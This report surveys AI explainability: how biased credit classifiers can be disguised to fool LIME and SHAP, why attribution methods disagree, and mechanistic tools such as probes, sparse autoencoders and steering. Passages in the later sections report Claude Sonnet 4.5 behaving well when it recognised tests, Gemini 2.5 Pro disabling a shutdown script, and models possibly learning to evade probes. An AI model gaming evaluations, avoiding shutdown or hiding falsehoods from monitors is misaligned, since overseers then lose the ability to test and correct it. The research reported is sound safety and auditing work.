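SHAP was harder to fool when the disguise used two harmless variables. Slack and colleagues attribute this to the requirement that Shapley values add up to the full gap between the model's prediction and its average prediction, which tends to spread the scores over several variables when no single one stands out.

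The classifiers built to fool LIME always made the same decisions as the openly biased ones, but those built to fool SHAP did so for 91% of defendants, 80% of loan applicants and 75% of communities, presumably because they mistook some real records for artificial ones. LIME kept detecting the use of race until the disguised classifier could recognise artificial records quite accurately, then failed abruptly. SHAP began to fail when the classifier was less accurate at recognising them, but it failed more gradually.

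This is strong evidence that an explanation showing no bias can't establish that a model is fair if its supplier has something to hide. It doesn't show that an honest lender's explanations are wrong, since an honest lender has no reason to build such a disguise. The example is also extreme. An examiner could detect a lender that approved only men without explanation software, because the adverse impact ratio calculated from its actual decisions would be zero. A milder bias would be harder to find that way, and Slack and colleagues didn't test whether they could hide one equally well. They also didn't test Tree SHAP, which can work without altered applications.

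The result matters for adverse action notices, which Congress required in 1976. Shanklin and colleagues point out that one purpose of the notices was to prevent discrimination. Grouping variables gives a dishonest lender less to exploit. Sudjianto and Burakov swap whole groups at once, so an applicant's balance, limit and utilisation always fit together. They don't check whether one applicant's card debt is plausible beside another's payment history, so some artificial records would still be recognisable.

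Chauhan, Duguet and colleagues (2025) repeated the COMPAS experiment in *SHLIME*, with nearly identical results, and then multiplied each variable's LIME score by its SHAP score. The combined score was harder to fool than either method alone, but they didn't test it against a classifier designed to fool the combination. Multiplication also has a weakness, because the product is zero if either method gives race a score of zero.

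A vendor may be able to hide a variable's influence without disguising the model. *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation* (2025) showed that changing how a variable such as race is encoded before training can lower the importance SHAP gives it. An auditor would probably find this harder to spot than a disguised model, because it looks like ordinary data preparation. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) warns that auditors who rely on after-the-fact explanations cannot certify a model as fair. One alternative it offers is to inspect the model's weights directly.

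### When two methods give different reasons

Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and financial companies for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022). Twenty-two almost always used more than one method to explain the same decision, and 21 had often found that the methods disagreed. One described a loan denial where bankruptcy counted towards the decision in one explanation and against it in another.

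The interviewees cared about which variables came top, in what order and in which direction, but not about the scores themselves, which they didn't consider comparable across methods. Krishna and colleagues based their measures of agreement on this. Suppose two methods explain the same denial, with a plus for variables that raised the predicted risk:

| Place | First method | Second method |
|---|---|---|
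| 1 | Missed payment (+) | Missed payment (+) |
| 2 | Card utilisation (+) | Card utilisation (−) |
| 3 | Thin file (+) | Recent enquiries (+) |
| 4 | Recent enquiries (+) | Income (+) |

The lists share three of their four variables (feature agreement, 0.75). Two of those are in the same position (rank agreement, 0.5), two have the same sign (sign agreement, 0.5), and only the missed payment matches in both position and sign (signed rank agreement, 0.25). Two further measures compare how the methods order any set of variables the user chooses.

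The researchers applied six methods to models trained on COMPAS, German credit data, news articles and photographs. For a neural network trained on COMPAS, ten of the 15 pairs of methods ranked the variables in partly reversed order for at least some defendants. Agreement on the top five variables was higher, but the data had only seven variables, so two random selections of five would overlap by 71% on average. The methods disagreed more on the German credit data, which have 20 variables. On news articles, they rarely gave a word the same rank.

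Some of this disagreement is harmless. The gradient agreed closely with SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over slightly altered copies of the input, and integrated gradients agreed closely with gradient times input. The gradient and integrated gradients disagreed strongly with each other, as they should. The gradient measures how sensitive the output is to each input feature, while integrated gradients measure how much each feature contributed to the output, so the right choice depends on which of these the user wants to know.

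Krishna and colleagues then showed pairs of explanations for the COMPAS network to 25 people, about half of them academics. When the explanations disagreed, the participants picked Kernel SHAP 67% of the time and gradient times input 7%. In about a third of their answers, they preferred a method for its theory or because it was newer, and in another third they chose the explanation that better matched their intuition. Relying on intuition is risky because it can lead people to reject a surprising explanation that reveals a fault in the model.

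Fourteen participants had encountered disagreements in their own work. Seven of them followed a personal rule of thumb, five had no way to resolve the disagreements, and two measured fidelity. The paper's headline figure of 86% who used arbitrary rules or didn't know what to do refers to 12 of these 14 people.

Researchers at Arthur responded with *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023), in which they trained models so that different explanation methods would agree about them. This could help a lender avoid giving some contradictory explanations. However, two methods can agree and both be wrong, and the lender would be changing its model to make the explanations match.

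### Two good models with different reasons

Even a single method can rank variables differently after the lender retrains the model. Suppose income and the ratio of debt to income carry almost the same information. The model may rely mainly on income after one training run and mainly on the ratio after the next, and predict equally well both times. An accurate ranking then has to change between runs, unless the method leaves the two variables unranked. A ranking that stays the same is wrong for one of the models.

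Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, proved a general version of this result and verified it in Lean, a proof-checking language. They also found unstable rankings in 68% of 77 public datasets. They conclude that a lender's adverse action notice can depend on the random seed, the number that starts the training run. That is plausible, but their rankings measure a variable's importance across everyone in the data, so the 68% is not the share of declined applicants whose reasons would change.

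Their remedy is to average the scores from at least 25 models, which reduces reversals to below 1% and gives interchangeable variables tied scores. The averaged scores suit a validator who wants to know what matters in the data, but not a decline letter from a lender that uses only one of the models, because the letter has to give the reasons for that model's decision. The lender could instead make its decisions with the average of all the models. By the linearity axiom, the Shapley values of the average model are the averages of the separate models' values.

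Changing the type of model has a similar effect. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) found that boosted trees and linear models have systematically different attributions even when they make identical predictions. In its example, both models rate a defendant as high-risk, but the main reason is prior convictions for the trees and age for the linear model. Blattner and colleagues saw something similar in credit models.

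### The impossibility theorem

In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) studied what a user can infer from a score about the model's behaviour near one applicant. Their theorem covers every method that is both complete and linear. A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the model's output and the baseline output. It is linear if, when a model is a sum of separate functions of each variable, each variable's score depends only on its own function. Shapley values and integrated gradients meet both conditions.

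Suppose a user wants to know whether a slightly higher income would raise or lower this applicant's predicted risk, and has some rule for reading the answer off the score. Let $p_1$ be the rule's worst-case chance of being right among models where risk rises, and $p_2$ its worst-case chance among models where risk falls. If the lender could be using any of a moderately rich class of models, which includes most neural networks, then

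$p_1 + p_2 \le 1$

A coin toss also gives ½ + ½ = 1, so the score is not guaranteed to do better than guessing. The score depends on the model's output at the baseline, so in the proof the researchers keep the model's behaviour near the applicant fixed and change its output far away until the score takes any value they choose. Two models can therefore behave in opposite ways near the applicant and still have the same score.

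A score can mislead, as with the function $f(x) = x^2 - x$. Suppose the applicant has $x = 1$, while half the baseline applicants have $x = 0.8$ and half have $x = -0.8$. The applicant's output is $1 - 1 = 0$. The baseline outputs are −0.16 and 1.44, which average 0.64, so the variable's score is −0.64. Raising $x$ from 1 increases the output, because the slope there is $2x - 1 = 1$, but a user might conclude the opposite from the negative score.

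Bilodeau and colleagues extend this to all functions of the form $ax^n - x$, with $a$ drawn at random from a bell curve. They state that the score has the wrong sign between 25 and 50% of the time if the baseline average of $x^n$ is between ½ and 1. With the baseline above and $n = 2$, the sign is wrong 31% of the time. The result also requires $x$ to average about zero in the baseline, as it does in standardised data. If every baseline applicant instead has $x = 0.8$, the sign is wrong only 2% of the time.

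The theorem applies to two common uses of attribution. One is recourse, where an applicant wants to know whether to raise or lower a feature to improve the result. The other is checking whether a model responds to something it should ignore, such as a watermark on an X-ray. Shapley values satisfy both completeness and linearity, so the theorem doesn't show that the two can't coexist, contrary to Caraker and colleagues' summary. It also doesn't show that the scores are wrong about the gap between the applicant and the baseline, which is what a lender needs to explain in a decline letter.

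A worst-case result also doesn't show how often these methods fail on real models, so the researchers trained ten neural networks on each of eight datasets, five tabular and three of images. They changed one variable at a time by up to 10% of its range and checked whether the attributions had predicted the effect. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing in almost every case. The gradient and LIME did much better on some of the tabular datasets, but every method was close to guessing on images.

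### When attribution remains reliable

Attribution gives the right direction for a linear model, where the effect of a variable is the same everywhere. For a very small change, the gradient is reliable in any model with a smooth output. Boosted trees don't have a smooth output, but a lender can constrain them so that the predicted risk moves in only one direction as an input rises. That rules out the mistake in the $x^2 - x$ example, and the lender knows the direction without calculating attributions.

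Otherwise, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend changing the inputs and running the model. If a network's output can't change too abruptly, checking whether it responds to any of ten pixels could take about 20,000 runs. A lender's question is usually easier to answer. To find out whether paying down a card would get the invented loan applicant approved, the lender changes the applicant's utilisation figure and runs the model once.

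Correlated variables cause a different problem. In reply to Bilodeau and colleagues, *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) argues that scoring variables individually can fail even on very simple functions with one group of correlated variables, while scoring whole groups can work. This supports grouping related credit variables before ranking them, although the lender still has to choose a baseline.

### From photographs to credit files

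The image results that attracted the most attention are the least relevant to lenders. Guided backpropagation doesn't work on boosted trees. Shapley values would pass the randomisation test almost automatically, because they add up to the difference between the model's output and a baseline, and so have to change when that difference does. The warning that an explanation can look right without reflecting what the model did is more relevant to them. A missed payment is a believable reason for almost any denial, whether or not the model used it, just as an outline of a bird is a believable explanation of the label "bird".

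The other three studies used tabular data, either alone or alongside images, and two of them used the German credit data. Results from that dataset are a weak guide to lending today. It covers only 1,000 people, so Slack and colleagues tested their disguised credit classifier on about 100 applicants. It also has only 20 variables, while lenders may use hundreds. Methods would probably disagree more with more variables to choose from, as they did on Blattner and colleagues' larger credit models.

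*Managing explanations* (Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues, 2025), published by the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, warned financial regulators that current explanation techniques can be inaccurate, unstable and misleading.

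## How mechanistic methods explain a model from the inside

Attribution methods score a model's inputs. That suits credit decisions, because the letter to a declined applicant has to name items in the applicant's file. Attribution is much less useful for language models. Suppose a user asks for the capital of the state containing Dallas, and the model answers "Austin". Attribution would probably give high scores to "Dallas" and "capital", but it can't show whether the model first identified the state as Texas, because "Texas" isn't in the question and so can't be scored.

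Long texts make this worse, because attributing a 500-token answer to a 4,000-token input would produce two million scores. Even if every score were right, they would not show whether the model had computed how a sentence would end before starting it, or contained information that it left out of the answer. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability look for answers in the computations between input and output.

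### From raw activity to a probe

A language model represents each token as a list of several thousand numbers and passes the list through dozens of layers, each of which adds something to it. Much of what a layer adds comes from its neurons. A neuron takes weighted sums of the list, applies a nonlinear function, multiplies a fixed pattern of numbers by the result, and adds that to the list. Engineers who run the model on their own computers can record all these numbers, which are the model's activity, but a reader can't tell what the raw numbers represent.

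The simplest way to get something out of them is a probe. Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, trained probes on language models. These are linear classifiers that predict from a model's activity whether its input has some property. Suppose a bank wants to know whether its chatbot registers that a customer is describing fraud. Engineers collect 1,000 messages, label each one as fraud or not, record the activity $a$ at one layer, and fit

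$p = \sigma(b + w_1a_1 + w_2a_2 + \dots + w_na_n)$

Here $p$ is the estimated probability of fraud, and $\sigma$ maps the sum to the range from 0 to 1. The formula is a scorecard whose input variables are the model's internal numbers. Gurnee and colleagues varied how many neurons each probe could use, to see how widely the information is spread across the model.

If the probe works on new messages, the activity contains information about fraud, but the model may not use that information, as with lifting ability in the removals company's hiring model. A probe can find only what someone thought to label.

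### Training a sparse autoencoder

Models are hard to understand one neuron at a time because many neurons respond to things that seem unrelated. One neuron in an early image network responded to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. The usual explanation was superposition, the idea that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept a direction, meaning a particular mixture of many neurons. A sparse autoencoder is a small network trained without labels to find these directions, called features, and to reconstruct the model's activity from a few of them at a time.

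Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, give the usual formula for its first half, which turns activity $a$ into a list of strengths $f$. The second half rebuilds the activity from the strengths:

$f = \text{ReLU}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(a - b_{\text{pre}}) + b_{\text{enc}}\big), \qquad \hat{a} = W_{\text{dec}}f + b_{\text{pre}}$

ReLU turns negative numbers into zero, and each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is the direction of one internal feature. The list $f$ is much longer than $a$ (eight times as long in the autoencoders that Arora and colleagues used), but most of its entries should be zero. Training adjusts all the weights $W$ and offsets $b$ to minimise a loss, which in the classic version is

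$L = \|a - \hat{a}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i$

The first term is the error in the reconstructed activity. The second grows with the total strength of the internal features, so a larger $\lambda$ gives fewer active features and a less accurate reconstruction. Some newer designs fix the number of active features instead.

In a layer with only two neurons, whose activity is (2, 1), an internal feature with direction (0.6, 0.8) has strength 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2.0, ignoring the offsets. Multiplying the direction by 2.0 gives a rebuilt activity of (1.2, 1.6), which differs from the true activity by (0.8, −0.6), a squared error of 1. A second internal feature with direction (0.8, −0.6) and strength 1 would remove the error. But it would also raise the total strength from 2 to 3, so at these strengths adding it lowers the loss only if $\lambda$ is below 1.

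### Labelling internal features

The autoencoder's features are numbered but not named. To label one, researchers collect the passages of text in which it is strongest and identify what they have in common, now mostly by using another language model. The same procedure works for single neurons. For the neuron labels that Arora and colleagues used, a language model wrote 20 descriptions of each neuron, and the labels' developers kept the one that best helped a second model predict when the neuron would be active.

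A label like this describes what activates a neuron, which may differ from how the neuron affects the output. Leino and colleagues had found this difference in their image network, where a neuron's activity was a poor guide to its influence. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) gives an example from the language model Llama 3.1 8B. One neuron pushes the output towards "John" both when the text is about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and when it is about the Gospel writer John. The automated description of when this neuron is active doesn't mention John.

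### Testing a label by ablation or steering

Researchers therefore check how the output changes when they alter the internal feature or remove it, which is called ablation. Suppose the two-neuron layer, with activity (2, 1), feeds an output with weights (1, 0.5), so the output is 2 × 1 + 1 × 0.5 = 2.5. Removing the internal feature leaves activity of (0.8, −0.6) and an output of 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5, so the feature contributed 2.0 of the 2.5. The remaining 0.5 comes from the part of the activity that the autoencoder missed when it had only this one internal feature.

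Researchers have to decide what value counts as "removed", so they face the baseline problem again. If this internal feature has an average strength of 1.5 across ordinary text, setting it to that average instead of zero lowers the output by only 0.5. Arora and colleagues prefer averages because setting parts of a network to zero can create activity that the model never has in normal use, just as breaking the correlations among input variables can create impossible credit files.

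Steering changes a feature's strength while the model runs. Doubling it from 2.0 to 4.0 in the example would raise the output to 4.5. Weakening a feature labelled "Texas" should stop the model from answering "Austin" without impairing its ability to write sentences. Engineers can also steer without an autoencoder. They commonly average the model's internal activity over texts that have some property, subtract the average over texts that don't, and add or subtract the difference as the model runs.

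### The same arithmetic inside the network

The output in the example has a gradient of 1 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 1.0 with respect to the internal feature's strength. Strength times gradient is therefore 2.0 × 1.0 = 2.0, exactly the drop that ablation caused. The two agree because everything in the example is linear. In a real network, the output goes on to a nonlinear step, and then they can differ:

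| Next step | Output before | Output after ablation | Actual drop | Strength × gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passes the output on unchanged | 2.5 | 0.5 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Subtracts 1 and turns negative results into 0 | 1.5 | 0 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
| Caps the output at 2 | 2.0 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0 |

In the last row, the output is already at the cap, so a small change in strength doesn't affect it and the gradient is zero, even though removing the internal feature would lower the output by 1.5. Integrated gradients accounts for this effect by averaging the slopes along a path from the baseline. As the strength rises from 0 to 2, the slope is 1 until the output reaches the cap at a strength of 1.5, and 0 after that. The average slope is 0.75, and multiplying it by the change in strength, 2, gives 1.5.

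Researchers accept the error of the single gradient because ablation is slow. Llama 3.1 8B has about 459,000 neurons for each token, so testing them one at a time would take about 459,000 runs per token. Attribution patching estimates all the effects at once. It compares two prompts, such as "The parents" and "The parent", after which the model should prefer "are" and "is" respectively. For a unit $v$, which can be a neuron or an internal feature, the estimate is

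$\text{score}(v) = \big(v(x) - v(x')\big)\,\frac{\partial m}{\partial v}$

Here $x$ is the first prompt, $x'$ is the second prompt (the baseline), and $m$ is the model's score for "are" minus its score for "is". Leino and colleagues also compared two possible outputs.

Arora and colleagues used scores of this kind to find circuits, meaning small parts of a network that are enough for one task. For each of four sentence patterns they took 300 pairs of prompts, kept the units with the highest scores, set all the others to their average activity, and tested what remained on 40 new pairs. Their measure of faithfulness is the share of the model's preference that the circuit $C$ keeps:

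$\text{Faithfulness} = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}$

$M$ is the whole model and $\varnothing$ is the model with every unit set to its average. If the right verb scores 6 points higher than the wrong one in the whole model, 1 point higher in the averaged model and 5.5 points higher in the circuit, faithfulness is (5.5 − 1) ÷ (6 − 1) = 0.9. A second test removed the circuit and kept everything else, which should eliminate the difference between the two verbs.

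With integrated gradients, autoencoders still gave somewhat smaller circuits than neurons. A method called RelP closed the gap. It treats each nonlinear step as fixed for a given input and needs one backward pass instead of ten. With RelP, about 200 neurons performed almost as well as the whole model. Earlier researchers had underrated neurons partly because they measured a layer's combined output, which requires circuits about 100 times larger.

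An attribution graph adds weighted arrows between active units. In the simplest form, an arrow's weight is the first unit's activation times the gradient of the second unit with respect to it. Anthropic researchers published graphs like this in 2025 using transcoders, which are related to sparse autoencoders and imitate what a layer's neurons compute. Arora and colleagues repeated one of Anthropic's case studies, the question about Dallas, using ordinary neurons. Their software found 257 important neurons. They picked 23 with especially clear descriptions and sorted them into groups such as "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin".

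So the model does seem to identify Texas as a step toward answering Austin. When the researchers suppressed the "Texas" group, it still named a state capital, but of a different state. Steering changed the top answer for five of the six groups, though the researchers chose the steering strength separately for each group, which makes some success more likely. In a more systematic test on 50 such questions, changing the activity of a single neuron from the "say a capital" group switched the model's top answer from the capital to the state in most cases.

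The subtraction, the baseline and the gradient all come from older attribution methods. Mechanistic researchers changed what those methods explain, from items in the input to parts of the network. They also made intervention a routine test. After scoring a part, they remove or steer it and see whether the output changes as they would expect from its label. Leino and colleagues had already done both on a small scale. The tools that lenders bought mostly just ranked the input variables, and outsiders such as Blattner and colleagues were the ones who changed the top four and ran the model again.

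### What autoencoders miss

An autoencoder explains its own imperfect copy of a model's activity. One way to measure the effect of the errors is to replace the activity at one layer with the copy and see how much worse the model's predictions become. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated that even with the best autoencoders of the time, the model predicted only as well as one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. Neel Nanda, who leads Google DeepMind's interpretability team, replied that it is hard to convert the drop in performance into computing power reliably, but he agreed with the general point. This test replaces the activity at only one layer, and a circuit study may need copies at many layers at once.

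An autoencoder that copies a model's activity imperfectly might still be useful, so researchers tested autoencoders on practical tasks. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, a 2025 study by Kantamneni and others, compared probes that read autoencoder features with probes that read raw activity, on 113 datasets. Earlier work had reported advantages for autoencoders, but the study calls these "illusory" once the competing methods are strong enough. Kantamneni and others had reached some favourable conclusions themselves, and dropped them after adding better comparisons. Autoencoder probes also performed poorly when the test data differed from the training data.

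Newer designs haven't changed this much. The autoencoders in *Shaped SAEs* (2026) beat earlier ones on a standard benchmark but improved only marginally on the 113 datasets. Other studies report positive results, mostly from comparisons with weaker methods. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), a survey, notes that some studies compared autoencoders with probes that read only the last token. Letting the ordinary probe combine information from the whole passage reduced the autoencoders' apparent advantage, although the survey warns that this may not explain every difference between studies.

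*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) raises a more basic doubt, similar to the one Adebayo and colleagues raised about saliency maps. The researchers froze parts of an autoencoder at random values and trained only the rest. When a probe could use five internal features, these partly random autoencoders did only 3 to 8% worse than fully trained ones. A good score on this test is therefore weak evidence that training has found the model's real concepts.

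Probes and interventions can also mislead. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, point out that attribution, probes, autoencoders and even causal analyses can give plausible explanations of networks with random weights. They named the problem after a 2009 experiment in which standard brain-scan statistics found signs of social emotion in a dead salmon. Removing part of a random network also changes its output, so a change alone is weak evidence for an explanation. The Dallas result is more convincing because the answer changed to another state's capital, a specific prediction that a random network would be very unlikely to satisfy.

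### Google DeepMind's change of direction

In December 2025 Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced that it had stopped aiming for a complete account of how networks work. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, the team said it would choose problems that matter for the safety of advanced AI, try the simplest methods first and measure progress on practical tasks. It had spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, mostly trying to improve the balance between error and sparsity. Looking back, the team could not say how small the error had to be for an autoencoder to be useful.

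The team had learned more from practical tasks. It had expected probes built on a few internal features to generalise better to unfamiliar data, but they mostly didn't. Autoencoders also did poorly at making models forget things. But they were good at finding unexpected things, such as a hidden goal or signs that a model represents whether it has facts about a person. The team concluded that researchers who already know what they are looking for do better to collect labelled examples, and it gave autoencoder research a lower priority.

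An autoencoder that performs worse than a probe can still be useful, since the probe has the advantage of labels. But there seems to be little reason to use the autoencoder to detect something that people can already define.

The team's main example was Anthropic's work on Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had scored 0% for misaligned behaviour on the company's existing tests because it had become good at recognising tests and behaving well in them. When researchers subtracted a direction associated with that recognition from the model's internal activity, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%. Input attribution could not have produced this result, but the method was simple steering, and autoencoders did no better.

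Sometimes the researchers didn't need to look inside the model. Gemini 2.5 Pro occasionally disabled a script that was supposed to shut it down, even after an instruction to allow the shutdown. Its written reasoning suggested that it was confused because it couldn't both finish its math problems and obey. The researchers treated this explanation as a guess and tested it by stating in the prompt that shutdown took priority. The model then always complied.

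The team posted its plan on the Alignment Forum, where one critic replied that nobody can tell in advance how the most important scientific discoveries will be useful. The team had already conceded that undirected research might produce the largest breakthroughs, and its members disagreed about how much of it to do.

### Turning activity into words

Two methods from Anthropic in 2026 produce words instead of numbered internal features. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained two copies of a model together. One copy receives the activity $h$ from a single layer and writes a few paragraphs $z$ about it. The other receives only the text and tries to rebuild the activity. Training minimises the average error:

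$L = \mathbb{E}\big[\|h - AR(z)\|^2\big]$

$AR$ is the copy that rebuilds the activity, and the finished systems recover 60 to 80% of its variation. The loss doesn't require the text to be true or even readable. The researchers first trained both copies on summaries of ordinary text, then penalised the copy that writes the text for drifting too far from normal language.

The researchers tested the method on a couplet whose first line ends in "grab it". Before Claude Opus 4.6 began writing the second line, the text description of its activity already mentioned a rhyme with "rabbit". The researchers changed the rabbit in the description to a mouse and the carrots to cheese, reconstructed the activity from both the original and edited descriptions, and steered the model by the difference. When the steering was strong enough, the line ended in "mouse" or "house" instead, but steering succeeded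 only about half the time. This is fairly direct evidence that the model planned its rhyme, which scores for the words in the prompt could not have revealed.

The method also helped researchers trace a fault in early versions of Opus 4.6, which sometimes answered English messages in Russian or another language. The descriptions suggested that the model persistently represented the user as a native Russian speaker despite the English message. This led the researchers to faulty training data that paired translated prompts with untranslated answers.

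However, the descriptions often contain false details. For a passage about a historical dynasty, a description might name a king the passage never mentions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues treat the descriptions as leads to check by other means and put more trust in claims that recur over several tokens. An engineer can work that way, but a lender couldn't send an applicant reasons that often contain false details.

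The other method uses gradients again. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which Anthropic published in July 2026, introduces the Jacobian lens. The lens measures how a small change in activity at one layer would change the model's tendency to produce each word, now or later in the text, and averages the result over 1,000 prompts. Averaging separates a general disposition to use a word from effects specific to one prompt. The lens gives a ranked list of words for a particular pattern of activity.

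Some of those words appear in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to count to five while introspecting, the list included "halfway" and "done". When they suppressed this part of the model's activity, it could still write fluently but had trouble with more complex reasoning. The lens can name only concepts that fit into a single token. Anthropic estimates that it accounts for less than a tenth of the model's activity, in a passage quoted by the researcher Pranav Viswanath.

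### Reading neurons directly

The most disputed results of 2026 suggest that researchers gave up on single neurons too soon. In October, Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that superposition was the wrong explanation for the puzzling neurons in early image models. Cammarata, who now works at the interpretability company Goodfire, had helped make the original case for superposition. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of an article in MIT Technology Review, he found that a neuron that responded to both cats and cars was responding to a V shape that both have. In a preliminary audit of the language model Qwen3-32B, he estimated that about 90% of neurons have one main job, counting positive and negative activity separately. In a project he had started at OpenAI in 2023, about 1.7% of neurons were judged interpretable.

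Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, followed with measurements from another Qwen model. It is a mixture of experts, which means that each token passes through only a few of the model's many sub-networks. The Goodfire researchers switched off the weakest 92.2% of the neurons in the chosen experts, and the model's prediction loss rose by only 2.9%. They then had AI agents write descriptions of neurons and tested whether the descriptions were good enough to predict behaviour:

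- A model that read a description could tell with 95% accuracy whether the neuron would fire in a passage, compared with random text.
- Replacing a neuron's strong activity with activity simulated from its description repaired 73% of the repairable damage from removing the neuron.
- The agents could write text that made neurons fire more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

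The second result is the most impressive because it tests the description by its effect on the model. Random text is an easy comparison, since most of it is unrelated to any given neuron.

The pseudonymous reply *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) tested how far the sparsity result extends. It measured the share of neurons that 23 open models needed to keep their loss from rising more than 2.9%. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest has 36 times as many neurons, so the number needed per token rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. The Goodfire team had also left untouched one expert that processes every token. With that expert included, their rule keeps about 18% of the active neurons instead of 7.8%.

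Describing each neuron accurately is progress, but a person trying to read a whole model can't follow 286,000 of them for one word of output. Arora and colleagues had the same problem with their much smaller circuits and called for better ways to group neurons. Other critics doubt the conclusion itself. *Media Monitor* reports that Chris Potts of Stanford considers Cammarata's essay little more than a hunch, and that Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center thinks researchers understand less than 0.01% of what goes on inside the best models. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) asks whether the findings would hold for gibberish, malicious prompts and patterns a model has to learn on the spot, the cases where an explanation would be most useful.

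Shone and Dunlap, working in a fellowship programme at Anthropic, give Goodfire some independent support. They found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. The neuron that produces "John" for both the password tool and the Gospel looks confusing if its label describes only the texts that activate it, but much less so once the label describes what the neuron adds.

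Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, report that neurons chosen by their descriptions and effects steered models about as well as trained methods did. The neurons also detected harmful text better than a keyword search, but usually less well than a classifier trained on labelled examples, so a company that already has such examples will usually detect more accurately with a classifier.

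## Goodfire and Guide Labs: what mechanistic companies sell, to whom, and what they claim

Goodfire, the San Francisco company whose researchers measured Qwen's neurons, applies such methods to other organisations' models. It has raised more than $200 million since 2024, and its best-documented work is in data protection, medicine and AI research. Guide Labs, a much smaller company, trains its own language models around labelled concepts and presents lending as a possible use.

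### From Ember to a shared workspace

Eric Ho, Tom McGrath and Dan Balsam set up Goodfire as a public benefit corporation, a company with a stated public purpose as well as a profit motive. Ho and Balsam came from the recruiting start-up RippleMatch, and McGrath had founded DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team. *Goodfire raises $7M seed* (Deng, 2024) promised developers tools for debugging a language model and controlling its output, with less need for costly retraining or trial-and-error prompting. In December 2024, *Goodfire Ember* (Balsam, Deng and colleagues, 2024) introduced the company's first product, an interface that let programmers look up a model's internal features and strengthen or weaken them.

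Investors, including Anthropic, put another $50 million into Goodfire in April 2025. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called mechanistic interpretability "among the best bets" for making models understandable and steerable, according to Goodfire's *Announcing Our $50M Series A to Advance AI Interpretability Research*.

In February 2026 Goodfire raised $150 million at a valuation of $1.25 billion. Goodfire's *Understanding, Learning From, and Designing AI* describes the product as a "model design environment" that the company's researchers use and share with customers. It is meant for shaping and monitoring models, and for extracting scientific knowledge that models have learned and their makers lack. Goodfire wanted only a few partners at a time, probably because the work takes so much expert labour. This arrangement is closer to consultancy than to the monitoring software that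 Arize and Fiddler sold, which customers connect to their models and leave running. Goodfire has since released Silico, a tool that lets engineers look inside a model and adjust it during training.

According to the same announcement, Goodfire halved a language model's hallucinations by using interpretability in the model's training. A result like this needs a check that doesn't depend on the model's internal activity. If training rewards answers based on a probe of that activity, the model may learn to write falsehoods that the probe misses, and detected hallucinations would then fall faster than actual ones.

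### Finding personal data at Rakuten

Rakuten, a Japanese internet company, wanted to remove names, addresses, phone numbers and email addresses from customers' messages to its AI agents before the text reached outside model providers. Goodfire's detector had to be cheap enough to run on every message, miss almost nothing, and work in Japanese and English. For privacy reasons, Goodfire couldn't train it on real messages or even see them, so it used messages written by language models.

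Goodfire's *Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten* explains the design. Goodfire ran each message through Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, and recorded the model's activity at the end of the 12th layer. A sparse autoencoder turned the activity at each token into the strengths of 32,768 internal features. A random forest, which is a set of decision trees that vote, used those strengths to label each token as one of the four kinds of personal data or none of them.

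The researchers compared this probe with probes that read Llama's raw activity and with DeBERTa, a much smaller language model that they had fine-tuned (trained further) on this one task.

| Method | Result |
|---|---|
| Asking Llama 3.1 8B to find the personal data | F1 of 51% |
| Probe on Llama's internal features | F1 of 96% |
| Probe on Llama's raw activity | Got noticeably worse on real messages |
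| Fine-tuned DeBERTa | Matched the internal-feature probe on exact matches and beat it on partial ones |

F1 combines two percentages, the share of the detector's flags that are right and the share of the personal data it finds. The jump from 51% to 96% shows that Llama's internal activity contained information that a prompt did not bring out. But the probe had learned from labelled examples, while the prompted model had only its instructions, so some of the gain may come from the training. Goodfire acknowledges that fine-tuning can work well here too.

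If a message contains an eight-token address, an exact match requires the detector to mark those eight tokens and no others, while a partial match requires at least four of them. DeBERTa's advantage on partial matches means Goodfire's probe more often missed over half of an address or phone number, which is the worse kind of mistake for a filter meant to prevent leaks. Goodfire's *How Rakuten secures reliable AI experiences for 44M+ monthly users* nonetheless advertises "best-in-class recall", where recall is the share of personal data a detector finds.

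Goodfire also calculated that its probe was 10 times cheaper to run than GPT-5 Mini and 500 times cheaper than Claude Opus 4.1, for comparable accuracy. (The customer story gives the low end as 15 times.) These savings come from using a small model, and a probe on raw activity would achieve them too.

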